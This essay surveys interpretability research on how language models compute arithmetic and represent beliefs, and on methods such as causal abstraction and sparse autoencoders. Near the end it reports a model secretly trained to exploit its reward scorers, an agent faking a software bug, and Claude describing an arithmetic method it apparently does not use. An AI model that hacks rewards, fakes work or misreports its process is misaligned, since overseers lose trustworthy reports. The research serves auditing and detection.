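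To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to 80% of the numbers and used it to replace the models' representations of the other 20%. The helix worked better than a standard statistical summary of the representations, while a helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no useful effect. Removing the helix did about as much damage to addition as removing everything in the layer. But the helix wasn't enough for some other tasks involving numbers, so the models must represent something else about numbers.

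A model can use the same circles for sums and for questions about the calendar. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle, which might suggest a Clock with twelve positions. When they transferred the internal result of "6 + 8 =" to an unrelated question about months, the model often answered "February". When they transferred the result of the August question to an unrelated sum, it often answered 14, and sometimes 114, as if it had no information about the hundreds digit.

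Goodfire, an interpretability company that took part in the research, works through the same sum in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The answer to 6 + 8 leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, and 4 when divided by 5 or 10. These remainders fit 4, 14, 24 and so on, and larger circles narrow the answer to 14. The procedure is much like the one McCracken and colleagues proposed for small networks.

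Just 28 neurons in one layer do much of this computation. When Feucht and colleagues disabled them, accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%, but disabling all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The same 28 neurons also matter for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. However, the researchers could change the model's answers by moving its position on the circles only when they made the signal ten times as strong as normal, which suggests that the circles are only part of the explanation.

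### What Claude does and how Claude explains it

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, seems to add numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with its exact last digit. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it computes 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable substitute and followed how the substitute's features influenced one another and the answer. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 has the right last digit.

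When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method people learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5 and carry the 1. The tracing didn't show Claude using this method. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. This is plausible, because training to predict text rewards a model for describing carrying as people do, whether or not the model itself works that way.

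Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of Claude's computation, so the tracing can't prove that Claude doesn't carry. Still, Claude's explanation is poor evidence that it does. The school method and the traced method both give 95, so the correct answer doesn't help show which one Claude used.

### Whether these accounts conflict

The accounts of arithmetic in language models overlap more than their names suggest. A neuron that raises the scores of all even answers is a heuristic when viewed on its own. Together with a neuron for odd answers, it computes the sum on a circle that repeats every two numbers, and Feucht and colleagues found such a pair. Claude's path for the last digit does the same job as a circle that repeats every ten. Nikankin and colleagues mostly describe individual neurons, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark start with how numbers are represented, so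 both accounts could be partly right about the same model.

The two teams disagree about how organised the neurons are. Nikankin and colleagues think periodic features are only part of a more complex mechanism made of largely independent rules. Feucht and colleagues' results suggest more organisation. Their 28 neurons fall into separate groups, one for each circle, and the same neurons are used in several tasks, which one wouldn't expect from a collection of unrelated rules.

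But the two groups studied somewhat different things. Feucht and colleagues studied addition in one model, with numbers up to 100, and warn that their results may not apply to other models. Nikankin and colleagues studied all four operations in earlier models, using numbers up to 1,000 in the main one. They found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it. A model could have a fairly orderly method for adding small numbers and a messier one for multiplication.

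### Predicting answers to new sums

Two algorithms can give the same answer to every sum that anyone has tested and different answers to others. Nanda and colleagues' network used two such algorithms at different times. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it had memorised the answers, and by about 14,000 it relied on a method based on circles. It added the roughly 3,800 training pairs correctly both times, but only the later version could add the other 8,900. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats memorisation and the general method as two circuits that can exist in the same network.

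Nanda and colleagues could detect the second circuit before it affected the test results. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's errors on training and unseen pairs hardly changed. But removing the five frequencies hurt its performance on the training pairs more and more, which showed that it was coming to rely on them. However, they knew which frequencies to remove only because they had studied the finished network, and they had no general way to predict when accuracy would jump.

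The algorithm a model uses can also explain why it makes particular mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 82% of questions about months up to a year ahead, and most of its errors were on questions that went past December. A Clock with twelve positions should have no special difficulty there, because December is a position like any other. But a model that adds first must then convert 14 into February, and this extra step can go wrong. Feucht and colleagues checked this by transferring the model's internal result from months questions it had answered incorrectly to ordinary sums. In 63% of cases this produced the correct total, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

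Claude's explanation could similarly lead someone to expect the wrong behaviour. Carrying works for numbers of any length, whereas the traced method needs an estimate that narrows the answer down to about ten numbers. That is much harder for a sum in the billions than for 36 + 59. If Claude had no other method, it should become less reliable on long sums that it answers in one go, even though the method it describes would still work. (A model that writes out each step can use the school method on the page, whatever it does internally for short sums.)

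*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a general addition circuit like Llama's is a reason to trust a model on untested sums, as long as the model keeps using that circuit. It is hard to predict when the model will use it. Llama 3.1 8B can work out which month comes six months after August, but Feucht and colleagues found that it can't do modular addition when the question explicitly gives a modulus of 12.

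## Whether interpretability needs a theory of the task first

Researchers who traced addition through neural networks knew beforehand what addition is. Nobody has a comparable definition for most of what a language model does. Interpretability researchers can either start with a theory of what the network should compute and look for signs of it, or record the network's activity and look for patterns. Artificial networks are a better test than brains of Marr's claim that computational theory must come first. Researchers can record all of a network's activity, so missing measurements can't explain a failure to understand what it is doing.

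### Predicting the shape of a network's activity

The best case for starting with theory is an experiment by Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They applied the mathematics of optimal prediction to hidden Markov processes to work out what a transformer's internal activity should look like before they examined it. Such a process is always in one of several hidden states and emits a token with each transition.

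One of their examples is a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats this forever. Its states are A (about to emit the 0), B (about to emit the 1) and C (about to emit the random digit). Someone who sees only the digits has to infer the state. At the start, all three states are equally likely. If the first digit is a 1, it is twice as likely to have come from B as from C, because B always emits a 1 and C does so half the time. The process then moves from B to C, or from C to A, so it is now in C with probability 2/3 and in A with probability 1/3.

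Shai and colleagues call these probabilities a belief state. In symbols, a new token x changes the belief state η to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ lists the probability that each state emits x and moves to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

| Digits seen | A | B | C | Probability that the next digit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
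| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit, but not for the one after it. That digit is 1 with probability 3/4 after "1, 0" and always 0 after "0, 1". A network that did not track this difference would make worse predictions one step later. So even a network trained only to predict the next token should track the whole belief state.

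A belief state made up of three probabilities that add up to 1 can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from Mess3 and examined its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that every layer reads and adds to. They found a plane in this 64-dimensional space on which the activity formed nearly the same fractal.

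A search through 64 dimensions might find such a pattern by chance, so Shai and colleagues located the plane using only 20% of the data. The fractal still appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed into the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

Another process emits two random digits and then a third, which is 1 only if exactly one of the first two was 1. The distances between the network's internal states closely matched the distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95. The match with next-token predictions was much weaker, at 0.31. The researchers found the belief-state pattern only by combining all the layers, because no single layer contained it.

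This theory meets Marr's requirements for the computational level because it specifies a mapping from past tokens to belief states and explains why prediction requires that mapping. Theorists also didn't need transformers to develop it. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that several fields had arrived at the same quantity independently and traces one version to 1965.

### What the theory left open

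The theory determines what information a perfect predictor must keep, but not how to represent it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts the process with two random digits perfectly but lacks the simple linear arrangement of belief states found in trained networks. Nobody could have deduced that arrangement from the task, so it was a discovery about trained networks.

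In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), theory again left more than one possibility. Suppose a process has five independent parts, each needing three numbers to describe its state. A network could track every combination of states, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or track each part separately, which takes 5 × 2 = 10. Both allow perfect prediction. The trained transformers used about 10 dimensions. When the parts weren't independent, tracking them separately made predictions worse, but the networks still began that way and added dimensions later. The task alone doesn't explain this bias, which seems to come from how the networks learn.

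The theory also failed to match activity in the middle of a network until Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) took the network's design into account in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. An ideal predictor updates its beliefs one token at a time, whereas an attention head adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens at once. In the example above, an ideal predictor that has seen two 1s gives state A a probability of 1. Adding a separate correction for each 1 gives A a probability of only 2/3, because neither correction takes the other digit into account.

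When Piotrowski and colleagues added this restriction to their equations, they could predict the odd fractal that appears after the attention step and how quickly attention fades with distance. A later step in the network turns this fractal into the correct one. They present their work as top-down theory guiding the search for circuits. The theory did guide the search, but the version that succeeded included a fact about the network as well as the task.

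All these networks learned from processes that researchers had designed. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary English, and Shai and colleagues expected there to be too many for a residual stream to represent without compression. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, studied more realistic models. They gave six open language models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov processes and could read the belief states from the models' activity with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse, which suggests that the models use this information. However, Balcells and colleagues had chosen processes that the models could predict well.

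Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used more realistic text. He had a language model write ordinary prose while a hidden variable with eight values influenced its word choice, then trained a small transformer on that text. Beliefs about the variable could be partly read from the transformer's activity (R² = 0.49). But a control network trained on text in which the variable jumped between values at random reached 0.41, so most of the result came from recognising the current value rather than from knowing which value tends to follow which.

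*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches a large model for triangle-like arrangements without knowing which hidden states they might represent. Such a shape can also arise when several features cover different contexts. Only one of the candidate clusters had support from both prediction and intervention. When nobody can describe the process that generates the data, researchers can use this theory to decide what shape to look for, but not to determine what the shape means.

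### Testing an algorithm by swapping internal states

Causal abstraction starts at the algorithmic level. Researchers propose an algorithm, then test whether changes inside the network have the effects that the algorithm implies. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain this with a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third, in which case some part of the network should hold the partial sum. The test has three steps:

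1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and save the activity at the place that is supposed to hold 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activity at that place with the saved activity.
3. Check the output. If the hypothesis is right, it should be 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6.

A single swap isn't enough. If the place held the sum of the last two numbers, the swap would insert 5 + 6 = 11, and the output would be 1 + 11, also 12. Taking the saved activity from 4, 5 and 9 instead would separate the two hypotheses, because the first hypothesis gives 12 and the second gives 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the network to match the algorithm for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers report the proportion of swaps that match. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this proportion to measure how faithfully an algorithm describes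 a network.

Swapping can distinguish between algorithms that always give the same answers. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) studied how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price is between two limits. It proposed four algorithms that would all do this perfectly. Two check the price against one or both limits, a third compares the price's distance from the midpoint of the range with half the range's width, and the fourth treats the range as a single unit. For the two that check limits, the proportion of matching swaps was at least 85%, Alpaca's accuracy on the task. For the other two, it peaked at about 72%, compared with a baseline of about 60%.

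A computational theory of this task fits in one sentence and doesn't favour any of the four algorithms. The useful theory was a list of candidate algorithms, as in Love's comparison of prototypes and exemplars. But this method can test only algorithms that somebody has thought of, and Wu and colleagues warn that failing to find a match may only mean the search was poor.

Early searches assumed that each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) drops this assumption and learns a mapping that can find a variable spread over many neurons. This made the method much more powerful but also raised the question of how much freedom the mapping should have.

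### Starting from the activity

Sparse autoencoders, which describe a layer's activity as a mixture of a few features, don't require a hypothesis about the task. Davies and Khakzar contrast them with probes, for which a researcher has to choose a concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders mainly assume that a network represents many things but only a few at once, which is a theory about representation in general.

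In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers strengthened this feature, Claude claimed to be the bridge. They found the feature without predicting that it would exist.

Later work showed that these features are less fundamental than researchers had hoped. Patrick Leask and colleagues found in 2025 that larger autoencoders do more than add missing features to a fixed list. A feature for Einstein, for example, could be broken down into features such as "scientist" and "Germany". In the same year, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and the resulting features scored about as well on standard automated tests of interpretability as those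 from trained networks. An easily labelled feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text and be weak evidence of what the network has learned.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and it made research on autoencoders a lower priority. The comparison favoured probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. Autoencoders may still be useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for.

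Researchers rely on some theory when they label what they find. They typically name a feature after looking at the texts that activate it most, much as physiologists chose the word "bug" for cells that respond to small dark spots. Suppose a feature responds to lies told by characters in novels. Before calling it a deception feature, a researcher has to decide whether writing about a lie is the same as telling one. In their list of computational-level questions about deception in AI, He and colleagues include the definition of lying. They call this level "perhaps primary" but say interpretability researchers have studied it relatively little.

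Circuit tracing also depends on what researchers already know. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and traced a path from Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. They had chosen a question with an obvious intermediate step, so they could recognise that step in the trace.

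Researchers who start with a hypothesis can still find that their data contradict it. In "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to write rhyming verse one word at a time and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line, but found that it had often chosen the rhyming word before it began the line. By their own estimate, though, their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

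### The search for a workspace in Claude

Anthropic's best-known interpretability result of 2026 is harder to classify. In July, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has a small set of internal patterns for concepts it can report and reason with. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness, which holds that many specialised brain processes work separately and unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can access.

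The research in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) began with an idea from this field, that people can often put their conscious thoughts into words. The researchers therefore looked for patterns that affect what Claude might say. For each word in its vocabulary, they calculated which pattern makes Claude more likely to say that word, now or later, on average across a thousand prompts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the originators of global workspace theory, add in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing as they wrote their commentary, partly in response to their questions.

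But Gurnee and colleagues selected the patterns only for their connection with words, so the search did not guarantee that they would have other properties of a workspace, and the researchers were surprised that they did. For example, when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answers 8, and the pattern for "spider" appears as it works out the answer. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

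So the research started from a theory, but not the kind Marr wanted. The workspace theory describes how information circulates in a brain, whereas a computational theory would explain why predicting text requires such an arrangement. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a shared format lets a network store an intermediate result once and use it in many ways. But unlike Shai and colleagues, they don't derive the exact form of the representation from their explanation. They admit that they can't predict which computations will use the workspace, and that they chose its boundaries within the network partly after seeing the results.

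The theory did lead them to one risky prediction. If Claude reasons silently with patterns for things it might say, then changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on replies to requests to stop and reflect on its principles. They then tested it, without any such request, on summarising work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honest" raised the score to 0.22. In a second test, removing such patterns reversed only part of the improvement.

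### When several explanations fit

Even complete access to a small network may not reveal a single correct explanation. For example, a network might compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, by testing that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it might test separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". Both methods give the same outputs for all four possible pairs of inputs.

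In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) tried both research orders on networks small enough to search exhaustively. In one, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and then interpreted them. In the other, they started with candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both orders produced many explanations that passed the tests. Several circuits worked, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the same network.

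This is a problem for both sides, because starting with an algorithm didn't remove the ambiguity. One reply is that a logical function with four possible inputs provides few chances to catch a wrong explanation, so fewer explanations may fit a richer task. Some of the explanations may also be compatible, as when one includes a step that another leaves out. Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation has to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network.

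In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues (2025) found a more specific problem with causal abstraction. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may use any mapping between the two, however complicated. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity in the network. A powerful enough mapping can then work out the input from the activity and calculate whatever value the algorithm should have at that point. In effect, the mapping performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues got perfect scores on swaps in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task.

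The proof doesn't apply if only simple mappings are allowed, such as the linear ones that Wu and colleagues used, but this restriction requires a reason to believe that networks represent the relevant variables linearly. Shai and colleagues' results provide some evidence for this in small transformers, but the hand-built transformer shows that it isn't always true. Testing the mapping on new inputs helps to detect memorisation, but a powerful mapping might pass because it has learned the task itself.

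There is also a limit on how quickly anyone can find a circuit. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, 2025) proves that many natural versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour, are NP-hard or harder, even in simple networks. Several kinds of approximation are hard too. Van Rooij and colleagues had used the same type of argument against theories of the mind, but Adolfi and colleagues apply it to the task of interpretability researchers themselves.

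These results concern the hardest possible networks, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also found that a weaker goal is easy to reach, namely finding a working circuit with at least one unit whose removal breaks it. You can do this by removing units in a fixed order and using repeated halving to locate a point at which the circuit stops working. With a thousand units, this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of unnecessary units.

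A good theory can make the search easier in particular cases. Piotrowski and colleagues knew from their equations what pattern of attention to expect, so they didn't have to consider every subset of the network. But they had this advantage because they had designed the process that generated the data.

### Understanding or usefulness

Some researchers have responded to these difficulties by changing the goal. Neel Nanda had worked out how a small network does modular addition, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) he and his team at Google DeepMind argued that researchers should stop aiming for complete reverse engineering. They recommend choosing a measurable task that matters for safety, trying the simplest method first, and judging each method by how much it helps. This approach also starts with a task, but the researcher chooses it, and that task, such as detecting a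 lie, may differ from what the network is computing.

Others still want a full explanation. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended that goal in late 2025, and he and his colleagues have trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so that the circuits for simple tasks are small enough for a person to follow. Shai's group continues to derive what a network should represent from the structure of its training data. Balcells and colleagues argue that such a theory also explains what a representation means and where it comes from, which a successful probe alone can't do. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a common mathematical language for interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis, whether or not they start from a theory of the task.

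The workspace research shows how much interpretability can achieve by aiming for usefulness. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its workspace even when someone asked an unrelated question, such as what 17 times 23 is. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden goal. An auditor could use this warning sign without knowing why language models have a workspace. But the researchers knew the hidden goal, so they knew which words to look for. An auditor who doesn't know the goal has to decide which words are suspicious, which requires some idea of what should be in a model's workspace when it multiplies 17 by 23.
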